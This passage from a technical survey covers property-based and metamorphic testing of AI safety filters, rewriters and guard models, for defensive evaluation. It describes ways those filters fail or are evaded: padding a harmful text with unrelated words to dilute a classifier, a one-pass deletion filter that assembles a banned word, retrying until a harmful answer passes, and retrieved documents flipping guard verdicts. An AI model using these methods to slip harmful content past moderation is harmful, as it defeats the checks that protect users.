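All of the altered requests had already passed automatic checks. One model scored their grammar, and another rejected any that were more than twice as surprising, word for word, as the original. For most kinds of change, the requests also had to score at least 0.85 out of 1 for similarity in meaning, as measured by a third model. In two of the three subject areas, the guard model WildGuard then removed requests that it did not classify as harmful. That last check would be circular in a test of WildGuard, because it would remove exactly the altered requests that WildGuard had wrongly stopped classifying as harmful. Using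 a different guard model for the check would reduce the problem, unless both models made the same mistakes.

When a test needs real rewording rather than a change that a program can guarantee, LLMORPH lets the tester attach conditions to a relation and marks pairs that don't meet them as invalid. Human readers are still necessary, but the three researchers agreed only moderately on which apparent failures were real (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement).

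Terragni suggests running the same tests after every update and watching for changes in the failure rate, which can work despite some false alarms. If the test pairs stay fixed, many of those that cause false alarms will probably do so each time, so a jump from 6% to 11% would still be a reason to look closer.

### Tests written by language models

Thinking of good properties and writing generators for them takes skill and time, and language models can now do part of this work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, proposes properties, writes tests for them and reports the failures it classifies as bugs. Its instructions suggest checking for idempotence and whether the order in which functions run affects the result.

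The agent produced 984 reports on 100 Python packages, at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports drawn from the 80% that a language model had rated highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the developers. One report they sent to the developers concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter and sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended and came from a difference between calendars, so the agent had tested a valid input against a wrong property.

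Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs that included databases, compilers and the engines that serve language models. They reported 180 bugs. Maintainers confirmed 109, of which 44 duplicated reports that other people had made independently. Of the 65 new confirmed bugs, 23 had already been fixed. Maintainers had rejected three reports and had not yet answered the other 68.

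The rejection rate was low largely because the bugs were screened. A second agent had discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers had read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. When they sampled 30 unscreened failures from the agent's tests, only nine were real bugs. Because the sample was small, the true share of real bugs could be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

Of the 180 bugs, 156 were wrong results, which a tester notices only by comparing the output with a stated property. The rest were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. One of the wrong results came from a database function that replaces every occurrence of one string with another, much as a simple redactor does. When the input text was empty, it returned a null value with a warning instead of an empty text. A person writing examples by hand could easily forget that case, but a random string generator soon produces it.

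Of the agent's tests, 78% checked a property stated in the documentation. The agent would probably find fewer properties stated for a safety filter, because a moderation policy usually describes which texts are harmful and not how the verdicts on two related texts should compare. A developer may have to supply the properties and leave only the generators to the model.

No published study seems to have applied property-based testing, with both generated inputs and automatic shrinking, to a safety filter, though the closest work uses parts of the method. Moshood and colleagues generated their inputs, but they tested chatbots' refusals and did not shrink the failures. She and colleagues tested guard models without labels, using questions from existing benchmarks. Metamorphic studies of moderation services alter the wording or spelling of a text. Adding shrinking could improve such work considerably.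 In the main experiment by She and colleagues, the guard model read five retrieved documents of at least 1,000 characters each, and cutting them down sentence by sentence might show which sentence had changed the verdict.

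## Applying a rewriter twice

Text often goes through the same rewriter more than once. A user may quote a redacted message in the next turn of a chat, or a company may redact support tickets when they arrive and again when it archives them. If the rewriter is idempotent, the extra pass changes nothing. Even a rewriter with a single fixed rule can lack this property.

### Deleting "ab"

A filter that reads a text once from left to right and deletes every "ab" it finds is not idempotent. Given "aabb", it deletes the middle "ab", and the remaining letters form a new "ab". A second pass would delete that too, leaving an empty text.

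The deletion brings together two letters that were not neighbours before. An attacker can exploit this in any filter that deletes a banned word in one pass. If the word is "bomb", the filter turns "bobombmb" into "bomb".

The usual repair is a filter F that repeats the pass f until the text stops changing. F always stops, because every pass that changes the text removes at least two characters, so a text of n characters allows at most n/2 such passes. Since f doesn't change F(x), applying F again has no effect, and F(F(x)) = F(x). F(x) also contains no "ab", since f would have deleted it.

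Repetition can be slow. A text of 5,000 a's followed by 5,000 b's contains only one "ab" at a time, so F needs 5,000 passes and reads about 25 million characters. A faster program builds the output as it reads. When the next character is "b" and the output ends in "a", it deletes that "a" and skips the "b". It gives the same result but reads only 10,000 characters.

A finite transducer can compute the single pass f, so a check like BEK's would find a counterexample automatically. The check does not apply to F, because computing F requires counting arbitrarily many a's, which no finite transducer can do. Replacing f with F therefore makes the filter idempotent by construction but rules out BEK's other checks, such as whether the filter commutes with a second one.

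The proof that repeating F eventually stops changing the text needs a quantity that falls with every change, but that quantity doesn't have to be length. A redactor that replaces "Jo" with [PERSON_1] makes the text longer, but each change leaves one fewer name to replace. An HTML encoder has no such quantity, so applying it repeatedly to an ampersand changes the text every time. Placeholders also prevent the "aabb" problem. If the filter replaces "ab" with "[X]", "aabb" becomes "a[X]b", and the outer letters don't join to form a new "ab".

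Running a redactor twice can also give two people the same numbered placeholder. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a redactor writes tokens such as [PERSON_1] and [PHONE_NUMBER_2], and the service can later put the real values back. If a second pass catches a name that the first missed and starts counting from 1 again, two people will share [PERSON_1], and the service may restore the wrong name.

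### Three tests for a language-model rewriter

A language model that rewrites text offers no quantity that must fall with each pass. A tester can still apply any of three tests: the text stops changing, the meaning stops changing, or the result passes the classifier that triggered the rewrite. Here are some invented rewrites of "Pay me or I'll burn your shop down":

| First rewrite | Second rewrite | Same text? | Same meaning? | First rewrite passes? |
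|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay me or you'll regret it. | Pay me or you'll regret it. | yes | yes | no |
| Please pay me what you owe. | Please pay me the money you owe. | no | yes | yes |
| Please pay me what you owe. | Please get in touch. | no | no | yes |

Once a text stops changing, its meaning also stays the same, but no other implication between the results holds in general. For example, the first rewriter is idempotent on this input but still leaves a threat in place.

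Rewriting can change much of a text's wording but little of its meaning. In *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, language models rewrote their own texts. The edit distance between the two versions averaged 0.348, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), while their similarity in meaning averaged 0.949 out of 1. A tester would therefore report failures almost everywhere when comparing characters, but few when comparing meanings. However, a high average similarity doesn't rule out an occasional lost "not", which is the kind of change that matters most in a safety filter.

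### Fixed points, cycles and drift

A fixed point is a text that the rewriter returns unchanged, f(x) = x. A rewriter is idempotent if every output of a single pass is a fixed point. One that reaches a fixed point only on the third pass isn't idempotent, though its users may find that acceptable. In a cycle, the rewriter repeats a sequence of two or more texts. In drift, the text keeps changing, often in one direction, such as becoming shorter or more polite.

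A deterministic rewriter with a maximum output length has finitely many possible outputs, so if it is applied repeatedly to its own output, it must eventually produce some text a second time. From then on it repeats the same steps, so any drift ends in a fixed point or a cycle. This may take a very long time, and a rewriter that samples its wording can leave a fixed point or cycle after reaching it.

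Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, measured this for scientific editing. They gave GPT-5.5 the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers and asked it to improve the writing without changing the content. They then fed each result back with the same instructions, for ten passes in total, once at the default temperature and once at temperature zero:

| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
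|---|---|---|
| Abstracts with at least one pass that changed nothing | 94% | 100% |
| Average number of passes to reach that point | 4.66 | 2.60 |
| Abstracts unchanged by the tenth pass | 56% | 92% |
| Average edit distance on the tenth pass | 0.0055 | 0.0003 |

GPT-5.5 made most of its changes in the early passes. At temperature zero, the first pass changed the text by an average of 0.059. At the default temperature, the average edit shrank towards about 0.007, and the excess over that value fell by roughly 60% with each pass. An idempotent editor would change nothing after the first pass, so GPT-5.5 was close to idempotent but not fully idempotent at either setting.

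The third row of the table needs explaining because, at temperature zero, every abstract had at least one pass that changed nothing, yet 8% (four abstracts) changed on the last pass. A deterministic editor could not do this, because once it returned a text unchanged, it would always return that text unchanged. The model must have given different outputs for the same input, just as judges at temperature zero change their verdicts on a rerun. The exact fixed points that Wu and colleagues report are therefore passes that happened to change nothing, and a tester should repeat such a pass several times before relying on it.

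They also used a looser criterion, which required two passes in a row to change the text by less than 2% and the word count by less than 3%. Every abstract met it at both settings. This tolerance is sensible for style, but in an abstract of 1,200 characters it allows about 23 characters of edits, enough to turn "do not mix" into "do mix". The instructions probably also helped the abstracts meet the criterion, since they told the model to keep any sentence that was already optimal. A model acting as judge preferred the tenth version to both the original and the first revision for all ten abstracts it compared, and it found no loss of meaning, but no human experts checked.

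Asking a rewriter for new wording can make it cycle between versions. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in succession. The texts tended to alternate between two versions. One sentence about the filibuster called it "a safeguard to prevent" something, then "a protection to stop" it, then a safeguard again. The alternation persisted with higher temperatures, different prompts and even switching between models at each step. When the prompt asked for more varied grammar, a text differed by 0.68 from its direct paraphrase but by only 0.33 from the version two passes away.

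A tester who compared every other version would mistake such a cycle for a fixed point. The main score that Wang and colleagues use has the same problem, because it is one minus the average distance between texts two passes apart. A perfect cycle of two texts and a text that has stopped changing both score 1. They report a score of 0.86 for polishing, a task much like the editing that GPT-5.5 did. Their plots show that the texts alternate there too, which a reader could not tell from the score alone.

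Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, found similar behaviour in code. They asked models to make 300 successive changes to a small program. Short cycles and steps that led back to the same program were common. In 87% of the runs, more than 93% of the changes produced a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional random mutation procedure did not converge in this way, so the models were probably the cause.

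Drift matters more for safety, because it can remove content that nobody asked the rewriter to remove. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through chains of 50 rewrites with six models. Even when the instruction was to rephrase without changing the meaning, toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. This is a fault when the text is a witness statement, which has to keep any insult it quotes. On average, GPT-3.5 shortened the texts over the chain, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

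To estimate where a property would settle, they fitted a straight line to its values at the two ends of the chains:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the property towards I/(1 − s). For example, with I = 0.02 and s = 0.1, a toxicity of 0.9 falls to 0.11 after one chain, 0.031 after two, and eventually about 0.022. The first pass alone was a poor guide to the results of later passes. When asked to write a new text inspired by the old one, Mistral 7B produced less toxic outputs than Llama 3 8B after one pass, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine.

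Small losses also add up over different edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked models to edit a document and then undo the edit, ten times. This tests whether a model can reverse its changes rather than idempotence, but like an idempotence test, it needs no labels, because the original document is the right answer. The three best models, all from early 2026, preserved 94 to 97% of the content after the first round trip and 72 to 81% after the tenth.

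### Repeated self-correction and detoxification

These experiments concern general writing and editing. In the nearest work on safety, models correct their own harmful answers. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, gave Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, the openings of toxic texts to continue, then, over ten rounds, told it to make its answer less harmful. The instructions did not point out what was wrong. Toxicity fell and then levelled off, within six rounds on average. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, performance peaked after the first round and stayed there.

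This is limited evidence for idempotence. Liu and colleagues tracked scores, so the wording could have kept changing while the toxicity stayed level. The model's input in each round also included all its earlier answers and instructions, whereas a rewriter applied twice receives only its last output. In another experiment, they inserted immoral instructions at rounds 2, 5 and 8. A measure of toxicity inside the model rose immediately each time, even after several rounds of moral instructions. The stable state therefore depended on repeating the same kind of instruction, and a second rewriter with a different prompt could well disturb it.

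Detoxification studies show indirectly how much toxicity remains after a single rewrite. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote a collection of hate speech and trained GPT2-XL, an older language model, on the result. They mainly measured the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt would be toxic. This was 0.54 for the original model and 0.48 after training on text that another model, given a plain prompt, had rewritten once. The paper's full method lowered it to 0.18. This method suppresses words favoured by a model trained on toxic text, generates several candidates and picks one that scores well on both low toxicity and similarity to the original.

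The same classifier helped pick the candidates and later measured the toxicity, which favours the full method. But suppressing words without that selection step lowered toxicity to 0.26, so most of the gain doesn't come from using the same classifier twice. Simply asking the model to remove toxicity evidently left much of it in place, at least with the small, 3-billion-parameter rewriting model in this test.

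In Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, four models detected and rewrote their own toxic sentences, then trained on the pairs of original and rewritten text. The share of toxic answers on a set of difficult prompts fell from 33.7–39.5% to 8.0–21.5%. Like the GPT2-XL figures, these describe models after training and don't show how many rewrites were still toxic. Neither study reports what a second pass over the rewritten text would change.

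### Rewriting only when a check fails

A developer can make a rewriter more stable by putting a check in front of it:

f(x) = x if v(x) = pass, and otherwise a rewrite of x

If every rewrite passes the check, then f is idempotent, because the second pass has nothing to rewrite. Passing the classifier, the third test above, then guarantees passing the first. The system that Hu and colleagues built has this structure. It showed 117 of 120 flagged responses after one rewrite and a second check. The argument assumes that the check gives the same verdict each time, so a guard model that changes its verdict on a rerun can trigger another rewrite of a text that had already passed.

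Some tools that remove clues to a writer's identity use the same principle. In *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), one component confirms which suspected leaks of personal information are real, and the rewriter acts only on those. If there are none, the text stays unchanged. The paper states that this guarantees convergence to a fixed point, but a rewrite can introduce a new clue, so the process may never reach a text with no confirmed leaks.

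Other tools therefore limit the number of rounds. The tool in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) stops when a language model can no longer infer any private attribute or when it reaches the limit. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) describes a tool that stops at a chosen balance between privacy and usefulness, or at the limit. If a tool stops only because it reached the limit, its output may not be a fixed point, since running the tool again starts a new set of rounds that may change the text further.

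Trying again until something passes carries a different risk. For a live user study, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) used OpenAI's moderation classifier to screen chatbot answers and replaced each flagged answer with a new sample until one passed. No participant reported any content, and for ordinary requests the method is probably harmless. But suppose that for some difficult request 90% of the samples are harmful, and that the classifier passes 10% of harmful texts and 95% of harmless ones. With these invented figures, the outcomes are:

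| | Harmful answer shown | Harmless answer shown | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 9% | 9.5% | 81.5% |
| Repeat until one passes | 48.6% | 51.4% | 0% |

Each retry gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Every answer shown has passed the check, so both rows show complete success on the third test. Limiting retries keeps the risk closer to the first row's.

### What an unstable rewriter costs

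One risk of repeated rewriting is over-editing. *GRASP* (2026) presents a model trained to anonymize text over several rounds, with a reward that includes a minimum level of usefulness. When the researchers removed that minimum, usefulness fell with every round, from 0.815 to 0.650 on the main test set. Privacy on a harder test set improved, so a team that measured only privacy could have mistaken the change for progress. Shao and colleagues warn that strong detoxification can make text formulaic and remove sarcasm or emotional force.

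Even a single rewrite sometimes removes material the reader needs. In Hu and colleagues' study, some rewrites left crisis resources out of answers related to self-harm. A second pass could drop more such details, and the classifier is unlikely to flag the omission, because a missing helpline number doesn't make a text harmful.

The third problem is inconsistent records. In the pipeline from *Redacting Personal Data*, the redactor runs once, before the text goes to the model provider, the application's logs and the trace store, so all three receive the same redacted text. If a logging system applies an unstable rewriter again, its copy no longer matches what the model read. An investigator who reruns the rewriter on the original may get a third version. Developers can avoid this by storing the first output with the version of the rewriter that produced it, and by marking the text so that later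 stages don't process it again.

No one seems to have published a measurement of idempotence for a deployed safety rewriter or redactor. A team could easily test a redactor by running it again on a few thousand of its own outputs and counting how many change. The changes would be worth reading one by one because they could reveal information the first pass missed, such as a phone number removed only on the second pass.

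## Adding text to the input

The text a filter has to judge often grows. A chat gets longer with every turn, and an AI system that looks things up may paste whole documents in front of a user's question. Monotonicity then requires a classifier that flags a passage x to keep flagging it when any texts a and b are added before and after:

v(x) = flag ⇒ v(a + x + b) = flag

A change from pass to flag is no violation, because the added text may be harmful itself.

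### One listed word in four, then one in six

Suppose a classifier flags a text when more than 20% of its words are on a list of violent words, and the list includes "kill":

| Text | Listed words | Share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will kill you | 1 of 4 | 25% | flag |
| I will kill you tomorrow, Dave | 1 of 6 | 16.7% | pass |

The longer threat is more specific, but it passes. A text with k listed words passes once it has at least 5k words. For example, a 100-word letter with 30 listed words passes after the sender adds 50 words about the weather. Lowering the threshold only increases the number of words the sender has to add. At a threshold of 1%, the sender would have to add 2,900 words instead of 50.

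Any classifier that averages evidence over the whole text has this weakness. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of the text, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks, but 99% of attacks in long inputs that were mostly ordinary computer code.

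### Taking the maximum

A classifier can instead score each segment of the text separately and keep the highest score, much as Herzog and colleagues did with the features of Android apps:

s(x) = max(s(x₁), …, s(xₙ))

This design is monotone by construction, as long as the added text leaves the original segments intact. If the filter cuts the text into blocks of 100 words, adding 50 words at the front moves every boundary and may split a threat between two blocks. Overlapping windows, one starting at each word, avoid this problem for any passage at least as long as a window.

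However, every segment adds another chance of a false positive. If the classifier wrongly flags each harmless segment with probability p, independently of the others, it flags a harmless text of n segments with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this is about 1% for ten segments and 63% for a thousand.

The probes show the same trade-off:

| How the probe combines its token scores | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged |
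|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Maximum over tokens (five versions) | 0–1.7% | 1.9–82.1% |
| Maximum over averages of 10 neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The researchers set the thresholds using short inputs, which probably explains much of the 82%. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum removes most of these false positives, because one odd token can no longer trigger a flag. Averaging also keeps the guarantee for text added at the end. A chatbot's language model normally computes its activations at each token from that token and the earlier ones, so later text leaves the old scores unchanged, but text added at the front can change them all.

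A probe can also learn to handle long inputs through training, even if its design doesn't guarantee that it will. Another design, which gives some tokens more weight than others, missed 88% of the long attacks after training on short inputs and 1.3% after training on long ones. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much.

### Guard models given retrieved documents

Guard models usually read the whole input at once, and nothing in their design prevents added text from diluting a harmful passage. She et al. tested how much added text affects safety classification in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up documents and gives them to the language model along with the user's question. They used three of Meta's guard models, Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and gave the same classification prompt to two general models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

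For the input checks, each guard judged 6,795 harmful questions, once alone and once preceded by the five Wikipedia passages that a keyword search ranked highest for the question. For the output checks, eight language models wrote 54,179 answers to the questions with passages. The guards judged each answer twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and its passages.

| | Input checks | Output checks |
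|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Flips that turned a correct verdict into a wrong one | 72% | 64% of 150 read by hand |

Only a change from flag to pass breaks monotonicity. Every question on the input side was harmful, so each such change turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The share of harmful questions that the guards missed rose by 7.3 percentage points on average. Lost and gained flags together make up 10.9 points, so about 9 in 100 questions lost their flag and about 2 gained one. Random variation between reruns can't explain this imbalance, because it produces losses and gains equally often.

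Output flips are less one-sided. The team read 200 of them, including 50 from harmless questions, and found that 93 (46.5%) went from pass to flag and 107 from flag to pass. In 127 of the 200 (64%), a correct verdict became a wrong one. She and colleagues interpret the 64% as showing that guards often miss harmful content they had caught before. This is only partly right, because at most 107 of those 127 errors can be lost flags, so at least 20 were harmless answers that the guard newly flagged.

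The documents also removed false alarms. On 1,569 harmless questions, the input guards flipped about 14% of the time, and on average two thirds of these flips corrected a false alarm. These corrections still violate monotonicity, because adding documents removed a flag that the guard had raised on the question alone. She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate encyclopedic prose with safe content, in which case the documents would act much like a higher threshold.

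The rankings differed between the two tasks. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on inputs (24%) but the lowest of the three Llama Guards on outputs. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable on inputs but the least stable on outputs. A developer therefore can't assume that a guard's result on one task holds for the other.

One document caused most of the flips, and going from one to ten added few more. But for Llama Guard 4, the share of input flips that were lost flags rose from 55% to 95%. Replacing keyword search with semantic search lowered the flip rates, but many flips remained.

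The team tried two fixes. Giving gpt-oss-120b more room to reason lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 points on outputs. The smaller model often ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents lowered the flip rate for three of the five input guards and all five output guards. But for four of the input guards, lost flags made up a larger share of the remaining flips.

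### Later tests with longer texts

No one seems to have repeated this experiment directly. The closest later work is by Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, who placed harmful passages in neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The table gives the share of harmful texts that the guards flagged:

| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
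| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 9% | 7% |
| Average of all 13 models | 76% | 45% | 25% |

In a control where harmful material filled the whole input, the average fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution, as in the word-share classifier, and not from length itself. The study compares detection rates on different passages at each length, so it doesn't show how many individual passages stopped being flagged. A few models also gave unreadable answers on the longest inputs, which the researchers counted as errors. Similarly, *Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that five of nine lightweight guard models changed some verdicts from malicious to benign on lengthened inputs.

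The *LongGuard* results differ from those of She and colleagues in two ways. Detection kept falling as the text grew, and text on the same topic as the harmful passage did slightly less damage than random text. The earlier study's set-up may explain the first difference. Its questions were often short, so a single document already made up most of the input. The questions also came at the end, after the label "Question:", which may have helped the guards find them. Chen, Wu and Hu found that guards generally detected harmful passages better at the start or end of a text than in the middle.

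### Filters built to be monotone

Chen, Wu and Hu also tried a version of the maximum. Their filter splits a long text into segments of 64 to 512 words and flags it if the guard flags the whole text or any segment. Across six guards, this raised the average F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, from 65 to 82. Most of the gain came on long texts. For 256-word texts, checking the whole text worked better on average than splitting it into segments of any fixed length. The F1 score doesn't show how many more harmless texts the filter flagged. Because the segments don't overlap, added text can still move a boundary so that the filter no longer flags a text it flagged before.

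Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) give a guarantee for short additions in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their method, erase-and-check, runs a filter v on the full text and on each version made by removing the last token, the last two tokens, and so on up to d tokens. It flags the text if v flags any of these versions. If v flags a passage, erase-and-check must also flag that passage with up to d tokens added to the end, because one of the versions v checks is the passage itself.

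The combined filter is still not monotone. Suppose v flags only the version with d tokens removed. If one more token is added, getting back to that version takes d + 1 removals, which is more than the filter tries, so it may no longer flag the text. The guarantee is that if v flags the original passage, the combined filter flags the longer text made by adding up to d tokens.

With Llama 2 as the filter and d = 20, the method passed 97% of harmless prompts, but 20 tokens is far shorter than a retrieved document. Covering additions at any position requires many more checks, each of which can produce a false alarm. With Llama 2, the team could erase only 12 tokens before accuracy and running time became much worse. A smaller classifier, whose training data also included shortened harmless prompts, still passed 98% with 30 tokens erased.

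Researchers have trained fully monotone classifiers mainly for malware. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) did this for malware and spam by forbidding negative weights, so that no feature could count as evidence of harmlessness. Making a classifier monotone can worsen detection. When Herzog and colleagues made the final stage of their Android detector monotone, its F1 fell from 48.1 to 38.4, a loss of 20%. Three older designs lost between 23% and 65% when the team made them monotone.

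This drawback may be partly unavoidable. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any detector robust to the attacker's permitted changes can be rewritten as a monotone one by transforming its features. No published guard model seems to have been trained to be monotone in added text.

### Flags on streamed output

A chatbot usually displays its answer while still writing it, so some filters judge the unfinished text. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that gives a verdict at the end of each sentence, and the chatbot shows only sentences that have passed. Others give a verdict after every token. If yₜ is the answer up to token t, monotonicity requires

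v(yₜ) = flag ⇒ v(yᵤ) = flag for every u > t

A flag on a prefix should persist as text is added. The system in *FreoStream* (2026) enforces this by stopping the answer at the first unsafe token, so no later verdict can reverse the flag. This amounts to taking the maximum over all prefixes and has the same drawback, since each prefix is another chance of a false alarm. The filter may also stop an answer before later words change its meaning. For example, an answer that begins "Mixing bleach and ammonia is a great way to clean" might continue "according to a viral post that put three people in hospital".

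Some systems continue after the first flag. An application using *PGuard* (2026) can report a flag, interrupt the answer or steer it in another direction. If it only reports, a flag may appear and later disappear, and the developer has to decide which verdict to use.

Some training methods encourage persistence. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), the training data for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels every prefix from the first unsafe point onward as unsafe or controversial. This teaches the model to keep its flags but doesn't guarantee it. The paper's own guard, StreamGuard, learns to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are. That estimate can correctly fall when the answer turns harmless, so losing a flag is not necessarily a fault in this design.

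There seem to be no published figures on how often streaming guards withdraw a flag. A team could measure this without labels by running the guard to the end of stored answers and counting how often it changes from flag to pass.

### Stricter and looser settings

Monotonicity also applies to a filter's settings. A stricter setting should flag everything a looser one flags. A filter with one score and one adjustable threshold satisfies this automatically, since any text that scores above 0.7 also scores above 0.4.

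*PGuard* gives each category its own threshold, so a new setting may be neither stricter nor looser than the old one. This happens, for example, when a developer lowers the threshold for violence and raises the one for self-harm. A new setting is guaranteed to flag everything the old one did only if the developer raises none of the thresholds.

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. A strict setting counts controversial texts as unsafe and a loose one counts them as safe, so if both settings use the same output, the strict one flags every text the loose one flags. This may not hold if the guard runs separately for each setting, because its output can vary between runs. It may also not hold if the settings differ in more than their threshold, for example if one uses a different model or an instruction to "be strict". Such settings need to be compared text by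 text, because the loose one may flag texts the strict one misses, even if the strict one flags 88% of harmful texts and the loose one 57%.

### When context makes a passage acceptable

The main objection to content monotonicity is that added text should sometimes change the verdict. A hateful sentence posted alone may deserve a flag, while an article that quotes the sentence to condemn it may not. A monotone classifier cannot make this distinction, because if it flags the sentence, it must also flag the article.

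Herzog and colleagues describe the general problem as a tradeoff for security. A monotone detector can't separate harmful items from harmless ones if the harmful items differ only in lacking some sign of harmlessness. In text, a few words can be such a sign. "You are worthless" is an insult, but adding "It is not true that" before it makes it reassuring. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) proposes a correction for toxicity classifiers that treats negation as a logical NOT, so that a negated phrase with a toxicity score of 0.93 would count as 0.07. A monotone classifier couldn't use this correction.

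Anyone can type "I am quoting this to condemn it" above a threat. A filter that accepts every such disclaimer is easy to fool, but rejecting them all will block journalists and teachers. Which error is worse depends on the product, and monotonicity doesn't determine which.

A narrower property avoids the objection by covering only irrelevant additions:

v(x) = flag, and a and b are irrelevant to x ⇒ v(a + x + b) = flag

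Here, added text is "irrelevant" if it doesn't quote, deny, explain or otherwise comment on the passage, or change what the user is asking for. She et al. use a related but stronger requirement, that the verdict should not change from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe when retrieved documents leave the safety of the question or answer unchanged.

Guard models violate the narrower property too. Replacing the retrieved documents with random Wikipedia passages lowered the input flip rate for three of the five guards but raised it for Llama Guard 4 and, slightly, for Llama Guard 2. A random passage rarely gives a good reason for treating a harmful question as safe, so legitimate use of context can't explain most of these lost flags.

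Random passages are therefore a good starting point for a test. They don't need to be harmless, because an extra flag isn't a violation, but the tester should read the failures in case a passage happened to be relevant.

For retrieved documents, a developer can also get the property by screening the user's question separately, without a better classifier. The documents then can't affect the verdict on the question, though they need their own check. Separate screening doesn't help when users paste irrelevant text into the question themselves.

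## Changing the rules a guard model reads

A guard's verdict can also change when the text stays the same and somebody edits the rules. Because a guard model reads its rules along with the text, a developer can forbid something new by adding a line, without retraining the model. Suppose a film forum has three rules:

1. No offers to sell weapons.
2. No insults aimed at other members.
3. No spoilers for films less than a month old.

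The post "Save your money, the butler did it" breaks only the rule on spoilers. If the guard flags it, the verdict after an edit should be as follows, where R is the list of rules, σ(R) is the same list in another order and r is a single prohibition:

| Edit | Correct verdict | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Move the spoiler rule to the top | flag | g(σ(R), x) = g(R, x) |
| Add "No advertising" | flag | g(R, x) = flag ⇒ g(R + r, x) = flag |
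| Delete the spoiler rule | pass | x breaks r and no other rule in R ⇒ g(R − r, x) = pass |

A tester can check the effects of reordering or adding rules without labels. Checking the effect of deleting a rule normally requires knowing which rule a text breaks, but some guards include that rule in their output. If a guard lists only the spoiler rule and still flags the post after that rule is deleted, at least one of its two outputs is wrong.

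A guard that ignored its rules and judged the text alone would pass every test of reordering and addition. Only deletion would expose it.

### Two probes of existing guards

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a deletion test and a shuffling test on existing models before building their own guard, the Latent Policy Guardrail. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small general language model, and a version of it that reasons at length before answering. They also tested the guard models DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply custom policies, and GuardReasoner-3B, which writes out its reasoning.

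| Model | Verdict became "safe" after deletion | Same verdict when shuffled | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 79.6% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 82% | 89.1% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | not tested | 65.7% | 60.7% | 67.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

In the deletion test, the team took texts that broke one or more rules and removed only those rules from the list. Every text should then have passed. DynaGuard-8B, the only model in this test built for custom policies, did worst and still flagged almost two thirds of them. When the team removed the whole list, the models passed nearly everything. The models evidently needed some rules to flag a text, but often didn't need the rule the text broke.

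The shuffling test used 2,000 texts from GuardSet-X, a benchmark in which a single rule decides each label. The models read the rules in their original order, in reverse and in random order. Between 11% and 34% of the texts received different verdicts depending on the order. (Li and colleagues also cite the large standard deviations of these rates, 31 to 47 points, as a sign of arbitrary flipping. But any yes-or-no measure has a standard deviation fixed by its average, and √(0.796 × 0.204) gives Qwen3-4B's 40 points, so these add no information.)

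DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict on only 13% of the texts but lost 7.4 points of accuracy, so at least three quarters of its changes must have turned a right verdict into a wrong one. If the model were equally accurate with any order, shuffling would correct about as many verdicts as it spoiled, so the benchmark's original order probably happened to suit this model. That order seems to have been a bad one for GuardReasoner-3B, which had the least consistent verdicts and became 6.4 points more accurate when shuffled. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B changed 11% of its verdicts with almost no effect on accuracy, because the corrections and new errors cancelled out.

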